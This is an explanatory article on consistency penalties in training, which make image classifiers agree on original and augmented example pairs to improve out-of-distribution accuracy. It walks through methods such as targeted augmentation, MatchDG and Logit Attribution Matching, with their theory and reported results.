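# Consistency penalties on original and augmented examples for out-of-distribution accuracy

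## Distribution shift, augmented examples and the consistency penalty

A consistency penalty is a term in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows when a model's response to a training example differs from its response to a copy altered in a way that should not change the correct answer. Researchers use such penalties to make models more accurate on data unlike the training data and to learn from unlabelled examples. The literature usually calls this consistency regularisation. Alignment regularisation and stability training are closely related methods.

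### A classifier that learned the background

Suppose an image classifier is trained to tell sheep from goats, using photographs in which nearly all the sheep stand on grass and nearly all the goats on bare rock. The network can score well on these photographs, and on new ones from the same collection, by recognising grass and rock, but it makes errors when a goat stands in a meadow. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) cites several earlier studies which found that real image classifiers' high accuracy on familiar data depended partly on background and image style.

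This problem is an example of distribution shift, in which the test data come from a different domain than the training data. A domain is a data distribution, formally a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. The photographs from one set of cameras form a domain, and so do the scans from one hospital. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training domain, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from another domain. The sheep-and-goat classifier has high in-distribution accuracy but low OOD accuracy.

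Colored MNIST, a standard test described in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021), reproduces the problem under controlled conditions. The images are handwritten digits, and the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the shape of the digit can exceed 75% accuracy. They colour the training images so that 90% of one class are green and 90% of the other are red. A rule based on colour alone is right on 90% of the training images, compared with at most 75% for a rule based on shape. The test images reverse the link between colour and label, so the colour rule's accuracy on them falls below 50%.

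### From an image to a loss

Most image classifiers work in two stages. The bulk of the network converts an image x into a list of numbers, its features, and a last linear layer converts the features into one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. Leaving out a constant term, the logit for class y is a weighted sum,

z_y(x) = Σ_u f_u(x) · w_uy

where f_u(x) is the value of feature u and w_uy is the weight between that feature and class y. If one feature is large whenever the lower half of the picture is green, and its weight towards "sheep" is large too, the background enters the prediction at this point.

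The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials: p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative natural logarithm of the model's probability for the correct class. Suppose an image of a goat on rock has logits of 2 for "goat" and 0 for "sheep". The softmax gives "goat" a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If changing the background to a meadow swaps the two logits, the probability of "goat" falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

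Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the original training examples. When background and animal almost always go together in the training set, a rule based on the background has nearly the same average loss as one based on the animal, and nothing in the objective favours the rule based on the animal.

### Adding altered copies

One remedy is to break the association by hand. The developer cuts the goat out of its photograph, pastes it onto a meadow and keeps the label "goat". The original and its altered copy form a pair, and the copy is the augmented partner. Augmented training puts both into the training set. With ℓ for the loss, x′ for the partner of x, and the label y unchanged, the contribution of one pair is

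½ ℓ(x, y) + ½ ℓ(x′, y)

This is called ERM on augmented data, or DA-ERM. Huang and colleagues first tried weighting originals and their augmented partners differently, but saw no significant effect on performance, so they fixed both weights at one half.

Augmented training treats the two images as separate examples that happen to have the same label. It makes no use of the fact that one came from the other. A consistency penalty does:

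½ ℓ(x, y) + ½ ℓ(x′, y) + λ · D(x, x′)

Here D measures how far apart the model's responses to x and x′ are, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that distance counts relative to the ordinary loss. Different methods compute D from features, logits, probabilities or loss values. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to augmented training. As λ grows without limit, the penalty approaches a hard constraint that the two responses be identical.

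Some papers compute the ordinary loss on the originals only. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses this form of the objective, with several augmented examples per original and a penalty based on the distance between feature vectors. The augmented examples then affect training only through the penalty. Because the penalty contains no label, a developer can apply it to unlabelled images, which augmented training cannot use.

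The penalty cannot be used alone, because a model that gives the same output for every input has zero penalty. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier with K classes and all its weights at zero, which assigns each class a probability of 1/K whatever the image. Its cross-entropy is log K on every example, no better than guessing. Only the ordinary loss steers training away from such solutions, so the choice of λ matters. Huang and colleagues chose λ on validation data, and the best value for their own penalty ranged from 0.2 to 100 across their experiments.

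### What the penalty adds

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 on both the original and its partner, while model B has a loss of 0.1 on the original and 0.9 on the partner. Let D be the absolute gap between a model's two losses, and let λ be 1.

| Model | Loss on original | Loss on partner | Augmented training | Gap | Augmented training plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
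| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Plain training, which uses only the original example, ranks model B above model A. Augmented training gives both models 0.5, so they tie. With the consistency penalty, A ranks clearly above B.

Model A's losses correspond to a probability of 0.61 for the correct class on both images. Model B's correspond to 0.90 on the original and 0.41 on the partner. In a two-class problem, A therefore classifies both images correctly, but B misclassifies the partner. The penalty can also favor a model with a higher average loss. A third model with a loss of 0.6 on both images is worse than B under augmented training, but better under the consistency penalty when λ exceeds 0.125.

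The example is stylised, since real training rarely ends in an exact tie. Augmented training also works against B's failure, because a high loss on the partner produces a strong push to reduce it. If a network can bring both losses close to zero, the gap closes by itself and the penalty has little effect. Huang and colleagues saw something like this with rotated digits. When the training rotations covered every test angle, augmented training did very well and no penalty improved on it. On Colored MNIST, however, augmented training stayed at or below 50% accuracy, while two different penalties reached about 72%, close to the ceiling of 75%. Another argument for the penalty is statistical and concerns how efficiently each method uses a limited number of pairs.

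### Invariance by training and invariance by design

A model is invariant to a change if the change leaves its output the same. Training with a consistency penalty makes a model approximately invariant, to the extent that training makes the penalty small and for inputs that resemble the training pairs. The alternative is to build the property into the network. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same filter at every position, so a shift in the image produces a matching shift in the layer's output, a related property called equivariance. Researchers have designed other layers for rotation and changes of scale. Built-in properties do not depend on the training data, but the designer needs an exact mathematical description of the change, which is available for rotation but not for moving the same goat to a different setting.

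Even for rotation, an ordinary network with the right training can compete with architectures designed to handle it. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares an ordinary residual network with three such architectures, using average accuracy on images rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction. The ordinary network scored 45.4%, and the special architectures scored between 38.5% and 56.9%. Wang and colleagues then trained the ordinary network on rotated copies, choosing the rotation with the highest loss at each step, and penalised the squared difference between the logits of the original and the copy. This raised its accuracy to 71.1%. Applying the same training to one of the special architectures gave the best result, 73.8%. These figures measure the combined effect of augmentation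 and the penalty, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the penalty alone.

### Matching pairs and matching distributions

Another family of methods compares whole domains. The best-known example, domain-adversarial training, trains the feature extractor so that a discriminator network cannot predict from the features which domain an image came from. It needs a domain label for each image but no pairs, so it can be used where pairs do not exist. Huang and colleagues note that DomainBed, a widely used collection of domain-generalisation tests, does not supply pairs.

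Matching distributions is a weaker requirement than matching pairs. Suppose two domains are each half sheep and half goats, and a single feature is 0 for sheep and 1 for goats in the first domain, with the values swapped in the second. The feature has the same distribution in both domains, so a discriminator cannot use it to tell them apart, yet its value changes for every sheep that moves from one domain to the other. A penalty on pairs would detect each of these changes. If each original has exactly the same features as its partner, the two collections of features also have the same distribution.

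Wang and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of this difference. They applied both kinds of distance to batches of originals and altered copies, and measured invariance by finding each image's nearest neighbours in the network's output space and counting how many were altered copies of that image. On handwritten digits with altered texture, training with a squared difference between paired logits scored 100%, and augmented training without any penalty scored 99.2%. Training with the Wasserstein metric, a distribution-level distance, scored 60.7%, and training with a discriminator scored 35.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the scores for paired and distribution-level distances differed by at most about eight points for every kind of alteration, and the Wasserstein metric scored higher than the squared difference for changes of contrast. Wang and colleagues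 suspect that the Wasserstein metric does worse in practice because it is hard to compute, so optimisation problems may partly explain the gap on digits.

### Early history

The oldest version of the idea uses derivatives in place of pairs. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) wanted a character recogniser whose output would not change under small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. They trained the network on both its output and the derivative of its output with respect to each distortion, penalising departures from a target derivative, which is zero for an invariant recogniser. If f is the network's output and x_ε is the image x rotated by a small angle ε, the derivative with respect to rotation is the limit of (f(x_ε) − f(x)) / ε as ε approaches zero. This is the difference between the outputs for the two images in a pair, per unit of rotation.

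Yang and colleagues credit the modern form of the penalty to Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*. Bachman and colleagues altered the model as well as its input, for example with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Each random perturbation turns the parent network into a slightly different child network, and the collection of children is the pseudo-ensemble. The penalty covered differences in the activity of each layer, including the output, with a separate weight per layer. In practice, they computed it between two randomly drawn children. With 100 labelled digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the penalty reduced the test error from 22.89% with dropout and added noise alone to 10.79%.

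Two 2016 papers made the method popular in semi-supervised learning, where most training examples lack labels. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through the network four or five times, with random transformations, dropout and random pooling, and penalised the squared difference between each pair of predictions. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, simplified this to two passes and penalised the mean squared difference between the two softmax outputs. A second variant compared the current output with a running average of the network's earlier outputs for the same image. Laine and Aila had to raise the penalty weight slowly from zero because the network otherwise easily got stuck in a degenerate solution with no meaningful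 classification. On CIFAR-10, the two-pass version cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels, but only from 6.05% to 5.56% with all 50,000. These tests used ordinary test images from the same datasets as the training images, so they are evidence about scarce labels and not about distribution shift.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, used stability training to limit how much a network's features and outputs change under the small distortions that compression, rescaling and cropping cause. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later tested the method on ImageNet data as a replacement for data augmentation. Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific transformations and was consistently more robust across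 a broader range of distortions, including types and strengths not seen in training.

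## Which pairs of examples share the same meaning

Slight compression or a small shift rarely changes what an image shows, so stability training can require the same output for an original and its distorted copy. Larger alterations can change the correct output. Replacing the background can remove a second animal, and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees can turn it into a 9. A consistency penalty should therefore compare only outputs that describe what the alteration leaves unchanged.

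### Three kinds of pair

The causal factors of an input are the aspects that determine its label, such as an animal's shape. Its non-causal factors are everything else, such as the lighting. Let s_k(x) be the information in x that is relevant to class k, and let y be the original example's label.

- In an all-class pair, s_k(x) = s_k(x′) for every class k in the task.
- In a one-class pair, s_y(x) = s_y(x′), but the information about other classes may differ.
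- In a covariant pair, the alteration changes the correct label from y to a different label y′, and the developer knows y′.

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* distinguishes all-class pairs from one-class pairs, but calls them "unlabelled" and "labelled" pairs. Those names can mislead, because the original image in an "unlabelled" pair may well have a label. Every all-class pair is also a one-class pair, but not vice versa.

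For an all-class pair, a penalty on any difference between the two outputs is justified. For a one-class pair, the penalty should cover only quantities for the labelled class. For a covariant pair, the outputs should differ, so a penalty can compare only how well the model does on each example, for instance by their losses.

### Applying the definitions

Suppose a photograph labelled "giraffe" also shows a zebra far in the background, and a developer cuts out the giraffe and pastes it onto another stretch of savanna. The two images contain the same information about giraffes, but only the original shows a zebra, so they form a one-class pair. Penalizing differences in every class's score would train the network to ignore the zebra. If the developer had instead slightly darkened the whole photograph, both animals would still be visible, and the two images would form an all-class pair.

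A handwritten 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6. Rotated by 180 degrees, it becomes a 9, and the pair is covariant if the task is to name the digit. But Colored MNIST puts 6 and 9 in the same class, so the same rotation leaves the label unchanged. Whether a pair is covariant therefore depends on the task as well as the two images.

Questions about edited photographs show the same dependence. Huang and colleagues reproduce examples that Agarwal and colleagues made in 2020 to test question-answering models. In one example, the question is how many zebras are in a photograph of two. Removing one zebra changes the answer from 2 to 1, which makes the pair covariant. In another, the question is whether a room is a kitchen. The correct answer is "no" before and after an edit that removes a toilet, although the toilet was useful evidence about the room. If an edit removed an object and the question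 was about that object's colour, the question would have no correct answer for the edited image, and the images would not form a usable pair.

Without special training, all three models still counted two zebras after the edit, when their answer should have changed, and two of them changed their answer about the kitchen to "yes", when it should have stayed the same. A penalty that forced equal outputs would discourage the kitchen error but reinforce the zebra error.

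### Generic and targeted augmentation

The easiest way to produce pairs is generic augmentation, which requires no knowledge of the task. For example, the common method RandAugment applies a random set of standard transformations to each image, such as resizing, rotation and colour changes. The copy usually keeps the whole scene, so most of these pairs come close to the all-class definition. But if both images show a sheep on grass, a classifier can treat them alike and still rely on the grass to recognise the sheep. Some generic methods do not preserve the label. MixUp blends two images and CutMix inserts a patch of one into another, and Huang and colleagues classify both as covariant.

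Targeted augmentation varies a cue that the developer already suspects of being misleading. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort the features of an input by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label in the whole population of domains. Photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain, supply an example of each combination:

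| | Predicts the label across domains | Does not predict the label across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in every domain | The animal itself | The direction the animal faces |
| Varies between domains | The habitat | Whether two or three trees are in view |

In a wildlife photo, a generic augmentation such as a horizontal flip changes only the direction the animal faces. Targeted augmentation changes the trees but keeps the habitat. Gao and colleagues also consider domain-invariant augmentation, which randomises everything that varies between domains, including the habitat.

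The theory covers linear regression with D training domains and unlimited data from each. The misleading features are unrelated to the label in the full population, but correlate with it by chance when D is small. If five cameras photograph elephants and all five happen to have a fallen log in view, taking more photographs with those cameras will not reveal the coincidence.

Let p_dom be the number of dimensions of the features that vary between domains, and p_robust the number of those dimensions that are useful for prediction. Let τ² be the variance of domain attributes between domains, γ² the ratio of τ² to the variance within a domain, and β_robust the true weights on the useful attributes. The results depend on the constant

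C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

which is the extra error of a model that ignores every domain-dependent feature. Here extra error means the expected error on the full population, beyond that of the best possible linear model. Gao and colleagues prove the following:

- Without augmentation, and with fewer domains than p_dom, the extra error is at least C(1 − D/p_dom). Generic augmentation has the same lower bound.
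- With domain-invariant augmentation, the extra error is exactly C, however many domains there are.
- With targeted augmentation and enough domains, the extra error has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to log D / D. The number of domains needed depends on p_robust, not on the larger p_dom.

Gao and colleagues simulated a case with 5 useful dimensions, 500 misleading ones and γ² = 10. With 50 domains, the lower bound for plain training is already 90% of C. At these settings, their theorem guarantees that targeted augmentation beats plain training only between about 240 and 311 domains, but in the simulations it also did so outside that range. Generic augmentation helped only when data were scarce (5,000 examples in total), because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

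They then tested three real datasets. For iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. For Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, they randomly varied the colour of the laboratory stains. For BirdCalls, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the microphone gain.

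Compared with the best alternative method, targeted augmentation raised OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 from 75.3% to 90.5%. It also raised macro F1 from 33.3% to 36.5% on iWildCam and from 31.8% to 37.8% on BirdCalls. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The gains were smaller with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Fine-tuning CLIP with targeted augmentation improved on fine-tuning without augmentation by 1.1 points on Camelyon17 and 2 points on iWildCam.

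Gao and colleagues also tested how much preserving habitat matters. When they pasted animals onto any background, the iWildCam score fell from 36.5% to 34.7%, still above the 30.2% of plain training. Mixing bird calls across all regions reduced the BirdCalls score from 37.8% to 33.7%. On recordings from familiar microphones, mixing across all regions did no worse (76.0% against 75.6%), so a developer who checked only in-distribution performance would have missed the loss.

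These experiments used augmented training without a consistency penalty, so they are evidence about which examples to pair, not about the effect of the penalty. They also expose a difficulty in defining a pair, because a pair can preserve the correct label and still remove useful evidence. An African elephant pasted into a Guatemalan forest is still an elephant, so the causal factors are intact. But habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden, and training on this pair teaches the model not to rely on it.

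### Generated and photographed partners

An image generator can turn a photograph into a drawing, which copying and pasting cannot do. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to convert photographs into the art, cartoon and sketch styles of PACS, a standard test whose four domains are photographs and these three styles. The converted images covered about 10% of the training data. Adding them to the training set gave an average OOD accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 83.3% for RandAugment on every image and 82.8% for plain training. A generator can change the object as well as the style, so a developer has to check that a converted giraffe is still recognisable as a giraffe before using its label.

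Some datasets contain natural pairs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired photographs of the same person in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The person's expression, hair and clothing may differ between the two photographs. Such a pair is valid for recognising the person, but it is valid for detecting a smile only if the person is smiling in both photographs or in neither.

### Learned translation between domains

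When no one can write down how one hospital's images differ from another's, a network can learn the difference from data. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that a function G(x, e) converts an underlying example x into its appearance in domain e, and that this conversion never changes the probability of any label:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y^e = y | X^e = G(x, e))

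Under this assumption, the original and its translation share the information that determines the label. Since the true G is unknown, Robey and colleagues approximate it with MUNIT, an image-translation network that separates an image into its content and a code for its domain. Replacing the code with a random one and decoding the result produces the augmented partner. The classifier then trains on the original images, with a penalty for differences between its predictions for each image and its partner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted probability distributions measures this difference. The penalty weight λ rises whenever the average divergence exceeds a chosen margin and falls otherwise.

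On Camelyon17 this method reached 94.8%, compared with 73.3% for plain training. The gap combines the effects of the new images and the penalty. Varied colours alone may account for much of it, since training with hand-designed stain changes reached 90.5% in a separate experiment by Gao and colleagues. Robey and colleagues also kept the penalty but replaced the learned translator with five standard augmentations. All five performed well on Camelyon17, but the translator performed best. On a collection of satellite images, the full method improved on plain training only slightly, from 51.3% to 52.3%.

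The Colored MNIST experiment separates the contributions more clearly. The translator turned a red 5 into a green 5, for example, so the images in each pair differed only in colour, the misleading cue. Each of three domains served in turn as the test domain, and the one with the colours reversed was the hardest.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
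| Plain training | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Augmented training with translated images | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Penalty with fixed λ | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| Penalty with adjusted λ | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| Penalty with adjusted λ, plus ordinary loss on translated images | 59.0% | 33.2% |

With the same translator, the penalty therefore gave higher accuracy than augmented training did, but the result depended heavily on the choice of λ. Colored MNIST also violates the method's assumption, because the label influences the colour. The good result shows that pairs can be useful even when the theory's conditions do not hold exactly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that the theory requires the true G, which none of the experiments had access to.

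MUNIT still has two weaknesses. It learns to map images from the pooled training domains back to that same pool, so it may never produce the style of an unseen hospital. It also trains without class labels. Robey and colleagues observe that cell patterns survive in their sample translations, but nothing in MUNIT's training explicitly requires a translated image to keep its diagnosis.

### MatchDG: finding partners among existing images

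If several domains are available, the partner can be a real image from another domain. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) use "object" to mean a set of inputs with the same causal factors, such as photographs of one item from several angles. Ideally, a developer would pair images of the same object, but most datasets do not record which images show the same object. Pairing any two images of the same class is easier, but Mahajan and colleagues argue against it and against the related method of giving each class the same feature distribution in every domain.

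Their counterexample has two input values, x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α. The label is 1 when the causal factor x_c is at least 0, and α depends on the domain. The causal factor is distributed as follows:

| Domain | α | x_c when the label is 1 | x_c when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In both training domains, x₁ runs uniformly from 2 to 4 for label 1 and from −1 to 1 for label 0. So within each class, a representation that uses only x₁ has the same distribution in both domains, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the positive examples, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. Penalizing differences between the representations of matched objects discourages the use of x₁, because an object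 with x_c = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in the first training domain and 3.5 in the second. The correct representation, x₁ − x₂, is 1.5 for this object in both domains.

MatchDG, the procedure that Mahajan and colleagues propose, tries to recover these object pairs. It assumes that two images of the same class have more similar causal factors than two images of different classes. It then proceeds in two phases:

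1. For each class, the algorithm takes the domain with the most examples as a base and matches each of its images with a random image of the same class from every other domain.
2. A network learns features that bring matched images together and push images of different classes apart. For a matched pair (j, k), the loss is −log[e^(sim(j,k)/τ) / (e^(sim(j,k)/τ) + Σ_i e^(sim(j,i)/τ))], where sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, τ is a constant and i runs over images of other classes in the batch.
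3. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces each match with the nearest image of the same class in the current feature space. Steps 1 to 3 make up the first phase.
4. In the second phase, a new network trains from scratch on the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the distance between the representations of matched images. Each batch also includes randomly drawn images, since some images are never selected as matches.

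MatchDG's first phase omits the classification loss, which could interfere with the search for matches. Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with each rotation angle as a domain. These datasets contain the same image at every angle, so the true matches are known. MatchDG recovered 28.9% of them for digits and 17.9% for clothing, compared with 15.8% and 2.1% for features from plain training.

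With training angles of 30 and 45 degrees and test angles of 0 and 90 degrees, plain training classified 59.7% of digits correctly. Random matches within the class gave 63.8%, MatchDG 69.7% and true matches 80.4%. The differences were smaller with five training angles, where Mahajan and colleagues also varied the share of true matches directly:

| Share of true matches | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
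| Random within class | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 81.6% |

When a quarter of the matches were wrong, the penalty gave at most half the improvement it gave with perfect matches. A few incorrect pairs can evidently remove much of the benefit, although neighbouring rows often differ by less than the variation between runs.

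MatchDG was less successful elsewhere. On the DomainBed version of rotated digits, which uses all 70,000 images, it averaged 97.6%, slightly below the 98.0% of plain training. In a test on chest X-rays from three sources, Mahajan and colleagues shifted the training images of patients without pneumonia downwards to create a misleading cue. When CheXpert was the test source, MatchDG scored 59.0% and plain training 60.9%. When RSNA was the test source, MatchDG improved the score from 55.1% to 58.2%. Adding pairs from ordinary image augmentation, which are known rather than inferred, raised it to 64.3%, a larger gain than the inferred pairs had given.

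### Quality and quantity on ImageNet-9

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* tests how much the method of making pairs matters. It uses ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad object classes. Each augmented partner shows the object on a black background, and the test images place objects on the backgrounds of random other images. About 5% of the training images had partners. The penalty, Logit Attribution Matching, compares how much each feature contributes to the labelled class's logit in the two images of a pair.

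Original images were paired with versions that isolated the object in one of three ways. A bounding box keeps everything inside a rectangle, including some background. FCN, a neural network that assigns each pixel to a class, and GrabCut, an interactive segmentation tool, are meant to follow the object's outline. Plain training reached 83.3% accuracy.

| Method of isolating the object | Augmented training | With penalty | Difference |
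|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 85.2% | 85.9% | 0.7 |
| FCN | 83.9% | 86.6% | 2.7 |
| GrabCut | 86.0% | 88.1% | 2.1 |

GrabCut gave the best result both with the consistency penalty and under augmented training. FCN beat the bounding box only with the penalty and came last under augmented training, although the paper ranks it above the bounding box. The penalty improved accuracy least for the bounding-box pairs, perhaps because the two images in each pair still share a strip of the original background. The GrabCut score under augmented training varied by about one point between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

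The second test kept GrabCut and increased the share of training images that had a partner:

| Share of images with a partner | Augmented training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| 100% | 87.8% | 90.4% |

Training with the penalty was more accurate than augmented training without it, by 1.6 to 2.6 points, whatever percentage of the images had partners. With partners for 5% of the images, the penalty matched augmented training with partners for all of them. Going from 5% to 100% added 2.3 points with the penalty and 1.8 without it, too small a difference to establish that the penalty benefits more from additional pairs. Good pairs can be quick to make. On NICO, a similar dataset of animals and vehicles, segmenting an image with GrabCut took about three seconds.

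## Why agreement on pairs could carry over to new domains

On ImageNet-9, the augmented partners had black backgrounds and the test images had random ones, yet the penalty raised accuracy. A theory of consistency penalties has to explain how agreement on the available pairs can affect images unlike any of those pairs. One explanation uses a causal model of the data. In another, the penalty spreads correct labels from each example to its neighbours. A third is an attempt to bound the error on the worst altered copy.

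### A causal model and its theorem

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* assumes that two hidden variables lie behind every example: the causal factors x_c and the non-causal factors x_n. Together they produce the input x, but the label y depends on the causal factors alone. An example arises in three steps:

1. The two sets of factors come from the distribution P(x_c, x_n).
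2. Given both, the input comes from P*(x | x_c, x_n).
3. Given the causal factors only, the label comes from P*(y | x_c).

The asterisks mark what stays the same in every domain, namely how a scene becomes an image and how the scene determines the label. Only P(x_c, x_n), the mixture of scenes, may change. In the sheep-and-goat problem, x_c is the animal and x_n includes the background.

Two inputs with the same x_c and different x_n form a pair. A model is causally invariant if it assigns the same class probabilities to both members of every possible pair.

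Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that different causal factors almost always produce different inputs, and that every causal factor in the target domain also occurs in the source domain, which supplies the training data. Under these assumptions, a causally invariant model with the lowest possible cross-entropy on the source also has the lowest possible cross-entropy on the target.

The proof is short. For an invariant model, the probability of label y depends only on x_c, so call it Q(y | x_c). Averaging over backgrounds then has no effect, and the source loss becomes

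L_source = − Σ P_source(x_c) Σ P*(y | x_c) log Q(y | x_c)

where the outer sum runs over causal factors and the inner sum over labels. Each inner sum, with its minus sign, is a separate cross-entropy that reaches its minimum when Q equals P*. A model with the lowest source loss must reach that minimum for every x_c in the source. The target loss contains the same inner sums with different weights, and changing the weights leaves nothing to improve.

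The theorem guarantees the best achievable loss on the target, which can still be higher than the loss on the source. Suppose annotators call animals of one shape "goat" 90% of the time and animals of a more ambiguous shape "goat" 60% of the time. The best model outputs 0.9 and 0.6 in any domain. If the first shape makes up 80% of the source but only 20% of the target, the model's cross-entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.60, and no other model would do better.

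Invariance matters most for combinations that the source lacks. If the source includes goats in meadows, a model with the lowest possible source loss must handle them, with or without a penalty. If it includes none, the source loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions for goats in meadows, and only invariance extends the prediction for goats on rock to them.

Mahajan and colleagues proved a similar theorem about matched features, using a causal model with three more hidden variables. Theorem 1 constrains only the model's output, so it can also motivate penalties that do not match features.

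### How far the premises hold

The label rule must be the same in both domains. If two hospitals disagreed about which cells count as a tumour, a model that is optimal for one would be wrong for the other. No method that trains only on the first hospital's data can discover the second hospital's rule, so this problem affects domain generalisation as a whole, and consistency penalties don't make it worse.

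The premise that inputs reveal their causal factors is harder to defend. In a night photograph, a blurred animal may look equally like two species, while the habitat makes one of them 90% likely. On such photographs, a model that uses the habitat can reach a cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an invariant model. The theorem's two conditions then conflict, because the model with the lowest source loss is not invariant. This conflict matters little if such photographs are rare. If they are common, the developer can keep the habitat fixed within each pair, as Gao and colleagues did for wildlife cameras. This treats habitat as a causal factor, which is safe only if the link between habitat and species also holds in the new domain.

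The target may also contain causal factors that never occur in the source, such as a breed of goat with an unfamiliar shape. Agreement between two pictures of a familiar breed does not determine how the model should classify the new one. However, the premise that the target's causal factors all occur in the source still allows completely new backgrounds, and small violations of it do limited harm. If 2% of target examples have unfamiliar causal factors, they can add at most two percentage points to the error rate.

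Real training does not reach the lowest possible source loss, because the sample is finite and a network of limited capacity may have to trade accuracy on one kind of animal for accuracy on another. The source proportions then influence that trade-off. But if the model is invariant and no causal factor is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, the excess loss on the target is at most B times that on the source. With B = 10, an excess of 0.01 on the source can become at most 0.1 on the target.

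The remaining premise is invariance over all pairs, and training can check agreement only on the pairs it has. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. The augmentations change the colours of the whole photograph but never the background. Three rules fit the training labels perfectly:

| Rule for "cow" | Training accuracy | Agreement on colour pairs | Accuracy with backgrounds swapped |
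|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has the shape of a cow | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| The ground has the texture of grass | 100% | Yes | 0% |
| The ground is green | 100% | No | 0% |

A consistency penalty rules out the green-ground rule but cannot distinguish between the other two. The grass-texture rule has zero penalty and minimal training loss, yet it misclassifies every cow on a beach. It violates the theorem's invariance condition on a pair missing from the training set, a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. Raising the penalty weight or adding more colour changes would not help.

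A developer needs invariance only to the changes that separate the source from the target, not to every conceivable change. Pairs that differ only in colour would suffice if the new photographs differed only in colour, and they may be nearly sufficient for tissue images that differ mainly in their stains. If backgrounds will change, some pairs must differ in background. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* acknowledges that causal invariance is hard to verify or fully attain, and that the result depends on how well the available pairs represent all possible ones.

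### Counterfactual invariance

Theorem 1 lumps everything irrelevant to the label into x_n. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, instead name one attribute Z that should not affect the prediction. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

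f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with probability one. The inputs X(z) and X(z′) form a pair, so a penalty on real pairs pursues this property directly. But such pairs can be difficult to make. Few programs can reverse the sentiment of a product review and leave its topic, detail and style untouched.

Veitch and colleagues therefore consider ordinary data that record Z but contain no pairs. They show that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy a statistical condition, and that a developer can use these data to measure and penalise violations of it. The condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

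| Causal structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | A reviewer's star rating shapes the text; Z is the film's genre | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| The input causes the label; Y and Z may share a common cause | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; Z is its sentiment | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The input causes the label; the sample was selected by Y and Z | The same task, with only some combinations of votes and sentiment included | f(X) is independent of Z among examples with the same label |

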